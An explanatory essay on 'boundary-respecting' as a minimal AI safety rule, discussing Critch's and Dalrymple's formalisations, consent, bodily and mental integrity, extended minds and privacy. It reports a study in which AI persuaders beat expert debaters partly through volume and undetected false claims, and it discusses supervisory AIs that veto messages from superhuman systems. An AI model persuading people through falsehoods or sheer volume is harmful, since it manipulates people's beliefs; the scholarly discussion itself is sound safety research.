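# Consent, Welcome Intrusions and the Vagueness of Personal Boundaries

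## Boundary-respecting as a minimal rule for AI, and the problem of the surgeon

Boundary-respecting is a proposed safety rule for advanced AI systems. In its shortest form, it says that an AI should not cross the boundaries of persons. A boundary is whatever separates a person's protected sphere from the rest of the world. Skin is the plainest example, and writers on the subject extend the idea to the mind, a family's yard and national borders. The proposal developed on the forum LessWrong from 2022 onwards, mainly in posts by the AI safety researchers Andrew Critch and David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad.

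Surgery is a problem for the rule, and Dalrymple himself gave the example in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a dialogue from February 2024. A patient with a cancerous tumour agrees to let a surgeon cut it out. The blade goes through the skin, which is a very clear boundary crossing. What Dalrymple calls an "overzealous boundary-protector" would stop the blade, and the patient would have no way to override it.

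This is a bad result by Dalrymple's own standards. In the same dialogue he said he wants boundaries so that he can formalise injunctions against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation, a division he borrowed from the philosopher Garrett Cullity. A protector that blocks the surgeon keeps the patient's skin intact, but it leaves the tumour to grow, overrides the patient's decision and stops two people from cooperating.

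### Why anyone wants so short a rule

The usual alternative is to tell an AI system what people value and have it pursue that. Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023) begins with the problem that value is fragile and hard to specify, so a system can score well on the description while ruining something the description left out. He would instead specify the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water. Such a system would give people time to work on the harder problem with less at risk, though it would not itself bring about a good future. Dalrymple admits that "no catastrophe" is hard to specify too, but he thinks the difficulty lies mostly in connecting human concepts to the physical mechanisms through which an AI system acts, which is closer to scientific modelling than to ethics.

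He had put the hope in more exact terms in December 2022. Writing as davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, he called it the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means having to do with duties and prohibitions). The setting is a world-model, a mathematical description of how events may unfold, against which people can check an AI system's plans before it acts. The hypothesis is that there is a set of measurable features of those possible courses of events with these properties:

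- people can understand the features;
- if all of them stay near zero, humanity is very probably safe from existential catastrophe;
- technology within scientific reach can, with high probability, hold them at zero.

Nothing on the list has to measure how good anyone's life is. *Safety First* (2024), a post that collects Dalrymple's statements on the subject, includes his comparison with hearing, in which you can know that your ears are safe by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, without understanding music. Boundaries were his main candidate for the features. By 2024 the British government was funding the wider plan, with about £50 million over three years according to the dialogue. By then Dalrymple had also marked the 2022 draft as largely outdated and pointed readers to a newer programme document.

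A short rule has drawbacks, and he identified one early. *Safety First* quotes him as saying that the plan could probably stop people from dying of violence or pandemics but not of cancer, because cancer takes place inside the person's boundary. That limit is acceptable, since a safety system doesn't have to cure anyone. The case of the surgeon is worse, because there the system would stop the surgeon from curing a patient.

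If the system must only refrain from crossing boundaries itself, human surgeons can go on working and the loss is confined to robotic surgery, injections by machine and the like. If it must defend boundaries against everyone, it stops human surgeons as well. Dalrymple's wording has leaned towards defence. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) reproduces a comment in which he named "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings" as his favourite target for an AI system, less ambitious than human values as a whole. The 2022 draft has a narrower provision that counts only the system's own effects on the safety features, but it applies only for an initial period after deployment.

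The surgeon example shows that the rule prohibits some things people want and need, but the rule also permits some disasters. A commenter on the compilation, who also brought up surgeons, imagined an AI system that takes over the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops all maintenance. Everyone dies, even though the AI has crossed no boundary. Dalrymple's answer to such cases is the short list of constructive tasks, such as providing clean water.

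### Boundaries instead of preferences

The protector does not simply find out what the patient wants because boundaries appealed to these researchers largely as a way to avoid relying on preferences. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* (2024) quotes Critch's stated aim "to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences", and gives the example of a bacterium. You can respect a bacterium's boundary by leaving its membrane intact, without asking what it prefers or whether it prefers anything.

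In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch (2022) contrasts boundaries with preferences, which are idiosyncratic. He thinks a boundary can have a relatively objective meaning that different observers can verify, because defining one takes only information and causation. He suspects that this is why respect for boundaries could serve as common ground between very different agents, though he labels that part speculation. If he is right that observers can verify boundaries, an AI system could protect people by measuring their boundaries, without a theory of the good life.

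### Critch's definition

Critch begins with the state of the entire world at each moment and assumes that each state depends only on the one just before it. (Mathematicians call such a sequence a Markov chain.) He then divides the state at time t into four parts:

- Vₜ, the interior of the living system, which he calls the viscera. For a person this takes in organs and thoughts alike.
- Aₜ, the active boundary: the features of the boundary that the interior mainly controls. These are the system's actions.
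- Pₜ, the passive boundary: the features that the environment mainly controls. These are its perceptions.
- Eₜ, the environment, meaning everything else.

Together the four account for the whole world with no double counting. They need not be separate regions of space.

In the ideal case, the environment affects the interior only through perception, and the interior affects the environment only through action. In statistics, a Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off an inside from an outside in this way. Once you know the state of the blanket, learning about one side gives you no more information about the other. Critch defines a boundary as an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is directed because it has one channel inwards and another outwards, and approximate because real boundaries leak. By his definition, a living system must also make decisions that tend to preserve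 the whole arrangement.

He measures the leak with two quantities. Infiltration is

Infil = Aggₜ Mut( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Mut stands for conditional mutual information, the number of bits you learn about one variable from another when you already know the variables after the vertical bar. Here it measures how much better you could predict a person's interior and actions a moment later if you knew the state of the environment as well as their present interior, actions and perceptions. If your prediction would be no better, everything that was about to affect the person was already passing through their perception, and infiltration is zero. Agg is any way of combining the moments into one figure, such as an average or a maximum.

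Exfiltration is the mirror image:

Exfil = Aggₜ Mut( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )

This measure is how much knowing a person's interior would help you predict what happens next outside them, beyond what you could predict from their actions and surroundings. A device that read thoughts directly from the brain would increase this measure. The boundary is perfect when both measures are zero.

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the same field, called the post his favourite thing on LessWrong in a year but questioned its four-way division. In the comments, he doubted that a boundary sorts neatly into active and passive halves, since the interior and environment may both control some features, or neither may. Critch replied that one could calculate each side's share of control and sort the features by that. This is workable, but the division's objectivity then depends partly on how one chooses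 to calculate the shares.

### Dalrymple's definition of piercing

Dalrymple approached the same kind of event in terms of prediction. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* proposes that we could largely define an agent's safety as the preservation of its boundary. A reader listed some awkward cases and asked what "piercing" a boundary would then mean, and Dalrymple answered.

He wrote that a boundary divides an abstract causal model, not physical space. In one model of a person, the outside world gets in only through the senses. A second model has the same parts but lets anything outside directly affect anything inside, so it can fit events that the first cannot. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the first model predict worse, relative to the second, than it otherwise would have.

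Ordinary speech does not pierce a person's boundary, since hearing is already in the model. A gift of food probably does not either, so long as the person has the usual control over whether to take it. Withholding a cure from someone who is dying definitely does not, because an omission has no counterfactual impact. Encasing someone's house in concrete while they are inside probably does, because they can no longer walk to the nearby streets, as a model of a typical person would predict they could. Dalrymple added that if the person is effectively a prisoner already, more concrete makes no further difference to the prediction error.

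### The same cut twice

Suppose a surgeon and an attacker make the same incision with the same blade. Infiltration does not reliably tell the two apart, and it may well rate the surgery as the greater intrusion. Say that the blade either falls or does not, with even odds, and that the body's next state depends entirely on which. An anaesthetised patient perceives nothing, so the position of the blade supplies one bit about the interior that perception did not. A victim who is awake and sees exactly what is coming already has that bit in their perceptions, so infiltration is zero. No real victim sees an attack so completely, and a real stabbing would score above zero. Still, anaesthesia raises the score even though it is a kindness to the patient, and a clear view of the knife lowers it. Counting direct physical causes instead of bits would give the two cuts equal scores, which would still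 not distinguish surgery from assault.

A patient who has discussed an operation with the surgeon remembers what to expect. Because memory is part of the interior, the incision adds less new information to it. The same is true of a victim whose attacker has described in detail what he is going to do, so this reduction in new information does not distinguish consent from forewarning.

Piercing runs into the same difficulty. A model in which the world reaches a person only through the senses can predict neither surgery nor a stabbing, so both count as piercing. The obvious repair is to add to the model the fact that people who sign certain forms go on to have surgery. Surgery then becomes predictable and no longer counts as piercing. But a model can also learn the patterns of assault, and in a violent enough place it would predict stabbings fairly well. Anyone who includes surgery in the model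 of a normal person but leaves out assault has made a moral judgement before measuring anything. The prisoner behind the second layer of concrete shows that the measure tracks departures from the expected course of events, and people can expect to be wronged.

Another puzzle from the same comment thread reverses the case of the surgeon, who cuts through a boundary but does no wrong. The commenter observed that viruses generally do not break through a cell's membrane; the cell lets some of them in, much as it lets in nutrients. The virus then kills the cell, but he could not say, without mentioning preferences, what makes its entry a violation and the nutrient's not.

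Critch's idea of a decision rule could do better. Each of his living systems follows such a rule, a function from its present interior, action and perception to its likely next interior and action. He holds that a crossing is no violation if it proceeds in accordance with the other party's decision rule, as when two paramecia both open up to exchange DNA. This seems the right place to look, but it is awkward for surgery because the patient is unconscious and deciding nothing. To apply the test, you have to judge whether a decision the patient made last week covers this cut, and neither infiltration nor piercing contains that information.

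A boundary protocol, a procedure by which one system opens its boundary to another, such as asking and being answered, is supposed to fill the gap. Dalrymple used the surgeon to illustrate what protocols are for. He credited the idea to Critch and said that the full version, if it worked out, would be strictly better than his own use of boundaries, but that he did not see how to fill in the mathematics.

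### Terms, and two questions

The surgeon's case requires distinctions that ordinary speech blurs. Here, a crossing is any influence or access that passes a person's boundary other than through its ordinary channels, whether or not it wrongs them. A violation is a crossing that wrongs the person. A welcome crossing is one the person wants, whether or not they have consented to it. A beneficial crossing is one that leaves them better off, whether or not they want it. Consent is the person's own act or attitude that makes a crossing permissible when it would otherwise wrong them.

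Whether a crossing is beneficial and whether it is a violation vary independently. An operation that the patient agreed to but that goes badly through nobody's fault is a crossing that is neither beneficial nor a violation. If the same operation is forced on a patient who refused it and is completely successful, it is both. Critch's and Dalrymple's measures are attempts to detect crossings, but a safety rule has to pick out violations.

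The quick answer to the surgeon is to add "without consent" to the rule. The compilation's author gave the commenter this answer, saying that there is no conflict if the patient has consented, but added at once that consent does not always cancel a violation. The rule stays short if an AI system can recognise consent from a few kinds of evidence and a few conditions. But if the system must understand most of what people value before it can tell a real agreement from an uninformed, coerced or outdated one, the rule is no longer short. The reason for preferring it to a full account of human values is then gone, unless machines can simply learn such an account, which Dalrymple has since come to think more likely in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026).

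It is also unclear where the boundary lies. A reader of Dalrymple's dialogue pointed out that culture and local law set the limits of property and of communities, and that these "vary wildly". The reader then asked how much of a toxin one person may give another before it counts, giving as examples the carbon dioxide in a breath, a little alcohol, and a lot. If the boundary is drawn tightly, much that hurts people doesn't cross it. A critic of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* argued that if it is drawn widely enough to be safe, people cross each other's boundaries all day, and implied consent, rather than the boundary itself, has to determine what is acceptable in nearly every case. It remains to be settled whether some line between these two is firm enough for a short rule, given how much people differ about where it lies.

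## The body and the mind

The skin is probably the best candidate for a short rule about personal boundaries, because anyone can see it and it is the same in every country and century. Courts already treat it as a limit. Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, quote an English judgment of 1984 which held that "every person's body is inviolate". A rule based on the skin gives the right answer in most everyday cases but the wrong one in a few important ones, and the mind has no comparable boundary on which to base a rule.

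### How far the skin will do

Suppose an intruder creeps into your bedroom while you are asleep and injects you with a tiny amount of sterile saline, which has no noticeable effect. Douglas and Forsberg think he has wronged you more seriously than if he had only come into the room. In *What Does It Take to Trespass on a Person's Body?*, Douglas (2025) describes a well-meaning doctor who secretly injects someone with an effective vaccine that has no side effects. Douglas argues that the doctor still infringes a right against bodily interference, though perhaps justifiably. A rule that prohibited only harm would allow both injections, whereas a rule against piercing the skin would prohibit them.

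The skin doesn't work as the body's boundary in cases where nothing touches it. In another of Douglas's cases, Dan is asleep in a friend's flat, and the friend sucks almost all the oxygen out of his room without going in. Dan's blood oxygen falls and many of his organs are damaged. Nothing has gone through his skin, but it would be strange to say that the friend had left his body alone. Harm isn't essential here either. If the sleeper had dangerously high blood oxygen and removing the oxygen cured him, Douglas thinks the friend would still have needed his consent.

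He therefore offers a minimal definition, meant to capture only the clear cases. One person trespasses on another's body if and only if:

- they touch the body, or significantly alter its states by means that do not run through the other person's psychology; and
- the other person has the right against bodily interference, and has neither waived it (by valid consent, for example) nor forfeited it (by committing a wrong, for example).

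The first condition is a fair account of crossing a body's boundary, and only the second involves consent. This separation is helpful for a safety rule because a machine could check for touching and alteration before anyone had defined consent for it.

Breath and smoke also get past the skin without breaking it, because the lungs are open to the air. On Douglas's definition, the test is whether they alter the body significantly. One breath from a stranger doesn't, but an evening in a smoke-filled room might. Where to set the threshold for significance is a separate problem, which also arises with small touches.

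Removed tissue and transplants are easier to classify than they seem. A removed kidney is outside the donor's skin. Once transplanted, it is inside the recipient's, and the donor could not take it back without cutting the recipient open. Critch's definition also places the kidney within the recipient's boundary, since it now works as part of the recipient. People care what happens to their removed tissue because a laboratory could sell it or read their DNA from it. These concerns are about information and property, since nothing the laboratory does to the tissue alters the donor's body.

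### The nap in your bed

The philosopher Arthur Ripstein has a well-known example of a wrong without harm that doesn't involve the body. While you are out, someone lets himself into your home, takes a nap in your bed and leaves everything exactly as he found it. You never find out. He has not harmed you, but most people would say he has wronged you.

According to Ripstein, the nap was wrong because each person is entitled to decide how others may use what is theirs, and the napper used your bed for his own purpose without asking. A defender of the harm principle could reply that people would be frightened to leave home if careful intruders had permission to come in. That is a good reason against a general permission, but it doesn't explain what was wrong with the one nap that nobody discovered.

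The nap is a problem for anyone who hopes to detect violations by measurement. Training an AI system to avoid harm would not rule it out. A system that measured Critch's infiltration might register the saline injection, because something inside the body has changed without passing through perception, but it would score the nap at zero because no trace of it ever reaches you. To rule out the nap, the system needs prior information that the bedroom is yours, which it cannot get by observing your body or mind.

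### Mental integrity

The skull is not a useful boundary for the mind, because most of what changes a mind comes in through the eyes and ears, and people generally want it to. Any boundary has to be based on something other than whether an influence gets in.

The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argued in "Crimes Against Minds" (2014) that the law should recognise a right to mental self-determination. They found it strange, in a passage that Douglas and Forsberg quote, that cutting someone's hair may be a crime when deliberately causing mental suffering often is not. Their examples of interference include a restaurant that spikes drinks with an appetite enhancer, an online store that uses subliminal images, and the covert adjustment of someone's brain activity through an implanted electrode.

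Douglas and Forsberg compare two cases. In the first, a barista thinks a regular customer looks a little down and slips a mild, short-acting antidepressant into his coffee, which lifts his mood for a few hours. In the second, the customer looks wheezy and the barista slips in a mild asthma medicine. The two drugs interfere with the body to about the same degree. Giving him the antidepressant still seems to them a more serious wrong, or a different kind of wrong, and one explanation is that people have a duty to leave other people's minds alone as well as their bodies.

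This argument rests on intuition, and they don't overstate its strength. They think Bublitz and Merkel move too quickly from the claim that states should not alter people's minds to the claim that people have a right against it, since the harm this would usually do might be reason enough for states not to do it. They are also not convinced that the case for a legal right succeeds.

They also say that such a right could not cover every large effect on a mind. A persuasive argument may change someone a great deal, but they doubt that it infringes mental integrity, even if the person never agreed to hear it. They make the same point about the body. Making someone retch by spiking their drink violates their body, but making them retch by telling a disgusting story does not. The means matter, but they leave open which means are wrong.

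### Reasons, resistance and attention

Douglas has since tried to answer that question. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026), he holds that an action interferes with a mind if it significantly alters the person's mental states through processes that don't respond to reasons for or against the change. Drugs and electrodes are the obvious cases, but he also includes some influences that act through the senses, such as subliminal images and the loot boxes in computer games, which give random rewards to keep people playing.

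Douglas's article on bodily trespass shows how such a test would work. Ingrid knows that a lion is loose in the neighbourhood and tells Jarvis, because she wants his stress hormones to rise so that he will be ready to run. They do rise. This doesn't seem to be a trespass, although it would have been one if she had released a gas that had the same effect. If Jarvis had known that Ingrid was a prankster, or that the lion was a tame cub, his stress hormones probably wouldn't have risen, so his reaction was sensitive to whether he had a reason to be afraid.

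By comparison, someone might make a sleeping guest's foot twitch by flashing lights through his closed eyelids. The signal travels through the guest's visual system, but his reasons for or against moving his foot make no difference. Douglas finds it arbitrary to count moving the foot with a magnet as a trespass but not moving it with lights.

Octavia wears perfume on a date to make Pim feel attracted to her, and it works, by a process unrelated to any reason Pim has to like her. If insensitivity to reasons is enough for trespass, Octavia has trespassed, which is hard to believe. Douglas also considers counting as trespass any influence that a person finds hard to resist. This would include the flashing lights, but probably also Ingrid's warning, since people can't choose to stay calm when warned about a lion. He leaves the dilemma unresolved, because the narrow definition excludes cases that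 seem to be trespass and the wider ones include cases that don't. Supermarkets that pump out the smell of baking are a borderline case.

The test of reasons has another drawback as a short safety rule. To apply it, a system must know what counts as a reason for fear, attraction or a change of mind, which is a large part of knowing what matters to people. Douglas's thought experiment about the prankster suggests an easier version, which is to ask whether the reaction would have changed if the person had known the supposed reason was absent. He treats this only as a rule of thumb, but it may be the most promising thing in the paper for a machine to measure.

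Douglas cites other writers who defend a right to attention. Attention is harder to protect than belief, because any sound within earshot takes a little of it. In the comments on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, one reader thought that in most everyday cases a distracted person should become less distractible instead of blaming the speaker. The reader argued that if people could declare where their boundaries were, they could "mug" everyone else by doing so. The reader made an exception for an airhorn blown in someone's ear, where society has agreed to blame the person who blows it.

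### Dalrymple on speech, trades and advertising

Dalrymple's line in the same thread, between what arrives through the senses and what bypasses them, requires no theory of reasons. The legal chapter *Why Means Matter* defends a similar division, in which indirect interventions are stimuli that people perceive and direct ones act on the brain biologically. Dalrymple adds a limit on the stimuli themselves. A sound pierces the boundary if it does damage that isn't well described as a change of mental state. It also does so if it goes beyond the boundary's "operating conditions", as certain superstimuli would. (A superstimulus is an artificial stimulus that sets off a natural response more strongly than anything in ordinary life.)

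Ordinary speech does not pierce someone's boundary, and Dalrymple thinks this is probably true even when it distracts them. If you offer someone a bad trade, knowing they will accept because of an advertisement they have just seen, he holds that you have definitely not pierced their boundary, because you are exploiting a tendency you did nothing to corrupt. If you showed them the advertisement yourself, his answer is "maybe", depending on whether a model of typical human interactions already predicts how such advertisements affect people's decisions.

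The last two verdicts are hard to reconcile. A company could have one AI system show the advertisement and another offer the trade. Dalrymple's rule permits what the second system does, and also what the first does if the advertisement is of a familiar kind, but the customer still ends up with the bad trade.

Dalrymple called it a weak point of the concept that unprecedented superstimuli would count as violations while familiar patterns in advertising, which he wrote "are already pretty bad", might not. The standard can also weaken over time, because once persuasion by AI becomes a normal part of people's days, a model of typical interactions will include it and it will no longer be out of range.

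### Fourteen minutes of text

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive AI systems are through conversation alone, in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

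The human persuaders were good and had strong incentives. They included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI systems still did better than every group:

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
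| --- | --- | --- |
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from a separate estimate in the second experiment, for which 43 of the debaters came back and practised against the AI that had beaten them. Across the first two experiments, the AI systems shifted opinion by 13.9 points on average. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

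The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims. Participants could hardly tell when claims were false, as the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with their sense that the other party had made things up.

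When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. They detected no remaining effect from the human persuaders and no effect on a new decision about donating.

These conversations did not cross anyone's boundary by the test of perception, since participants read words on a screen and could leave after their second message. Whether they stayed within the operating range is less clear. No human types 294 words in a second, and the experiment suggests that this abnormal speed gave the AI its lead. But a newspaper article also presents many claims at once, and nobody thinks of newspapers as mental intrusions. The AI's effect was also only about 50% larger than that of the coached debaters, so it was hardly a superstimulus.

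Douglas's test is inconclusive. False claims worked about as well as true ones, which suggests that participants weren't responding to reasons. But Jarvis would also have panicked at a convincing lie about a lion, and he would have been responding to what he took to be a reason. Someone could check whether the same was true of the participants by telling them afterwards which claims were false and seeing whether their opinions moved back.

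These conversations probably did not cross anyone's boundaries. The size of their effect doesn't settle the question, because a true warning can change a person's plans more than any of them did. If people were wronged in some of them, it was because they were told falsehoods or because the speaker's identity was hidden. But this means that an AI system could hold such conversations with an entire electorate without breaking the boundary rule.

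### What the remedies would cost

Dalrymple wanted additional criteria for this sort of danger and suggested two in his comment. The simpler one would forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with humans at all. Isolated supervisory AIs of roughly human ability would examine each proposed action and could reject any that they could meaningfully interpret as a message.

This would deal with persuasion but make the system far less useful. It could not teach, give medical advice or warn a town that its water was contaminated. It also could not ask for permission, the proposed solution to the surgeon problem. Humans would have to obtain consent for it, or it would have to avoid anything that needs consent.

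Dalrymple's other suggestion is to use a criterion for deception proposed by the writer Mariven, which would leave honest conversation alone. Dalrymple himself objects that this requires the system to model people's mental states as beliefs about the world, which he says is not entirely accurate as science. It also brings back some of the modelling of minds that boundaries were supposed to make unnecessary. A ban on deception would not stop a system from persuading people with a large number of true claims chosen for their effect.

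The persuasion experiments suggest a simpler measure, which is to limit how much an AI system may write and how fast. Engineers could check such a limit without any theory of the mind. The drawback is that participants who talked to the slowed-down AI gave ratings about 12 points lower, on a 100-point scale, for what they had learned. Even with the limit, the AI would also be as persuasive as a champion debater, and its ability to talk to millions of people at once would still be new.

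### What the law protects so far

Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen (2025) point out in *The Right to Personal Integrity* that criminal justice long worked mainly through the body, and give quartering and the rack as examples. Protection for the mind is newer and vaguer than protection for the body. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their "physical and mental integrity", and some scholars think the older right to freedom of thought already prohibits manipulating people's opinions. Others want new "neurorights" against intrusion by devices that read or alter brain activity. In *Protecting the mental realm*, Istace recommends caution, arguing that the first step is to establish what existing human rights law covers.

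Some legislators have already acted to protect brain data. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution so that the law must protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, a company that sells headsets for recording brain signals, to delete the data it held on a former senator. UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in 2025. In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025, with Connecticut's change due to take effect in July 2026.

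The American state laws define neural data as information from measurements of the nervous system. California's definition excludes anything a company infers from other kinds of information. Your mood therefore counts as neural data if a headset detects it from your brain signals, but not if a chatbot infers it from your messages.

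## Devices, data and reputation

A headset that records brain signals sits on the skin, but within seconds the recording may be on a company's server. People also want to protect other things outside their bodies, such as their phones, the facts that others could learn about them, and their good name. Critch's idea of a boundary covers some things outside the body. In a passage that *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* reproduces, he counts a digital firewall as a boundary and allows for boundaries in abstract spaces such as cyberspace. But he warns that he doesn't just mean "an arbitrary constraint or social norm", and little except a norm protects some of the things furthest from the body.

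### From the pacemaker to the phone

Suppose a hacker reprogrammes someone's pacemaker by radio. The hacker touches nobody, but the heart's rhythm changes. Douglas's definition of bodily trespass covers this case, whether or not the pacemaker counts as part of the body, because it includes significant changes to the body that bypass the person's psychology. A prosthetic leg is a harder case. If a thief takes one from beside the bed, the sleeper's body is unchanged, so the definition doesn't apply. But the owner can't walk in the morning, and most people would think this worse than the theft of a television worth the same amount.

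Neil Harbisson, a British artist who was born unable to see colours, wears a device anchored in his skull that turns them into sounds. Carter and Palermos write in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition* that in 2004 he persuaded the British passport agency that this "eyeborg" was part of his body and could stay on for his photograph. In 2012, police officers who thought he was filming them tried to pull it off. Carter and Palermos imagine that the officers had damaged the device and scrambled his perception of colour, but left his biological body untouched. They think calling this mere property damage would show prejudice in favour of biological material, since someone with ordinary eyesight whose colour perception was scrambled would suffer the same harm.

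The best-known argument that an unattached object such as a phone can be part of a person comes from *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). Clark and Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, remembers the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. If Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, then Otto believed it before he opened the notebook, and the notebook is part of his mind.

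They don't extend this to everything a person looks up. Otto rarely acts without the notebook, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that this is necessary. They add that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with their person. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* quotes a later passage in which Chalmers writes that if the hypothesis is right, stealing a smartphone is "more akin to assault" than to theft.

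Carter and Palermos argue from two premises. The first is that intentionally harming a part of a person that is responsible for their mental faculties is personal assault. The second is that a device can be such a part if it is well enough integrated with its user's thinking. They conclude that intentionally compromising such a device is plausibly a personal assault. They don't try to prove the second premise, and they present the conclusion only as worth serious consideration.

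Their test of integration is whether the user and the device continually affect each other. Pen and paper pass during a long calculation, but a stored phone number fails because the user only reads it off. In their comparison, the same malware ruins two people's laptops. One laptop is new, while the owner of the other has spent two years arranging its folders, shortcuts and settings to suit the way he works. On their view, only he is a victim of assault.

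Carter and Palermos consider the objection that people can replace a laptop. They reply that once bionic limbs work as well as natural ones, the same reasoning would make destroying a limb mere property damage. They accept that backups make current hardware replaceable, but say the concern then applies to the online accounts where people keep the backups.

A more serious problem is that the test may include too much. Ruiz Rivera (2026), in *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, argues that Clark and Chalmers's account is vulnerable to "cognitive bloat", in which too many things, such as telescopes, turn out to be parts of the mind. Clark and Chalmers allow that a waiter at a favourite restaurant might hold some of a customer's beliefs about what he likes to eat. If that made the waiter part of the customer, an attack on the waiter would be an assault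 on both of them, and boundaries that overlap like this do little to keep people out of each other's way.

### Is property enough?

Someone may feel personally assaulted after a virus wipes their device. According to the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2017), the usual answer is that the virus erased their property, which they could have given up and which is distinct from who they are. Ruiz Rivera defends a similar position, arguing that, in ethics, calling the damage an assault either just follows from how the extended-mind view uses words or wrongly assumes that the right against assault protects people more strongly than the right against property damage.

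That last claim sounds wrong, since breaking a finger seems much worse than breaking a window, but property damage can also be very serious. Burning Otto's notebook would be a terrible thing to do to him even if his mind stops at his skull, because he would no longer know where anything is. That loss explains why the wrong is so serious, so we don't need a theory of where his mind is.

A safety rule that requires an AI system to leave people's bodies and property alone protects Otto's notebook, and the system needn't measure how closely Otto and the notebook work together. The rule also protects the new laptop, because it is property, whereas Carter and Palermos's test of assault leaves it out.

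Property works less well where the person doesn't own the thing they depend on. A company that deletes a customer's account, along with their photographs, diary and messages, is usually erasing data from its own servers. The manufacturer of a bionic hand might likewise own the hand's software and switch it off after a missed payment. The extended-mind argument gives a reason to object in these cases, but so would a law or contract that guaranteed people access to what they rely on, which would again be a protection created by agreement.

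Critch's measure of infiltration can treat a phone as part of its owner's environment or part of their interior, so someone has to choose before measuring anything. If the phone is part of the environment, a hack that wipes it causes no infiltration, because the owner learns of the loss by looking at the screen. If it is part of the interior, the same hack may cause a lot of infiltration.

Police in California stopped David Riley for driving with expired registration, found two guns under his car's bonnet and searched his smartphone without a warrant. Prosecutors used photographs from the phone at his trial over an earlier shooting. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court held that officers must generally get a warrant before searching the phone of someone they have arrested. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a visitor from Mars might take phones for "an important feature of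 human anatomy". Carter and Palermos see some sympathy for the idea of the extended mind in this remark, but they accept that the case does not make damaging a phone an assault.

The Court's reasons were mostly about information. A phone holds addresses, prescriptions, bank statements and videos, which reveal much more together than separately. Before phones, people could not carry all this around, so a search of their pockets revealed little. The Court still allowed officers to check a phone's case for a hidden razor blade and, with a warrant, to read the phone's contents. It therefore treated the phone more like a trunk of private papers than like part of a brain.

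The device matters even less when the data is stored elsewhere. Citing a brief by EPIC, a privacy organisation, the Court observed that people often don't know whether their data is on the phone or in the cloud, and that it "generally makes little difference". As the Federalist Society summarises the ruling, data in the cloud is not on the arrested person. If that data still deserves protection, the reason must be what it reveals.

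### Two accounts of privacy

In "The Right to Privacy" (1975), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that privacy needs no boundary of its own because it is a cluster of rights that people already have over their persons and property. If a neighbour uses an X-ray device to look at a picture in your safe, he infringes your right as the picture's owner to decide who sees it. On her view, people can wrong you by how they learn a fact about you or what they do with it, but not simply by knowing it.

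Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity holds that a flow of information is acceptable if it fits the norms of the setting in which it takes place. *IDP-Bench* (2026), a test of how language models handle personal information, lists the factors to consider: the roles of the sender, the recipient and the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions on passing it along. A doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer, even if the results are the same and the employer would be just as discreet.

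Thomson can also condemn the doctor who tells the employer, because he broke a duty of confidence. The two views differ more clearly when nobody discloses anything. Suppose a colleague stops drinking wine, has several medical appointments and buys a larger coat, and you work out that she is pregnant without searching her bag or asking her doctor. Thomson would say that you have done nothing wrong, which seems right. Now suppose that her employer runs software that draws the same conclusion about every woman in the company. Thomson can object if the employer uses the results to dismiss people, but not if it merely knows them.

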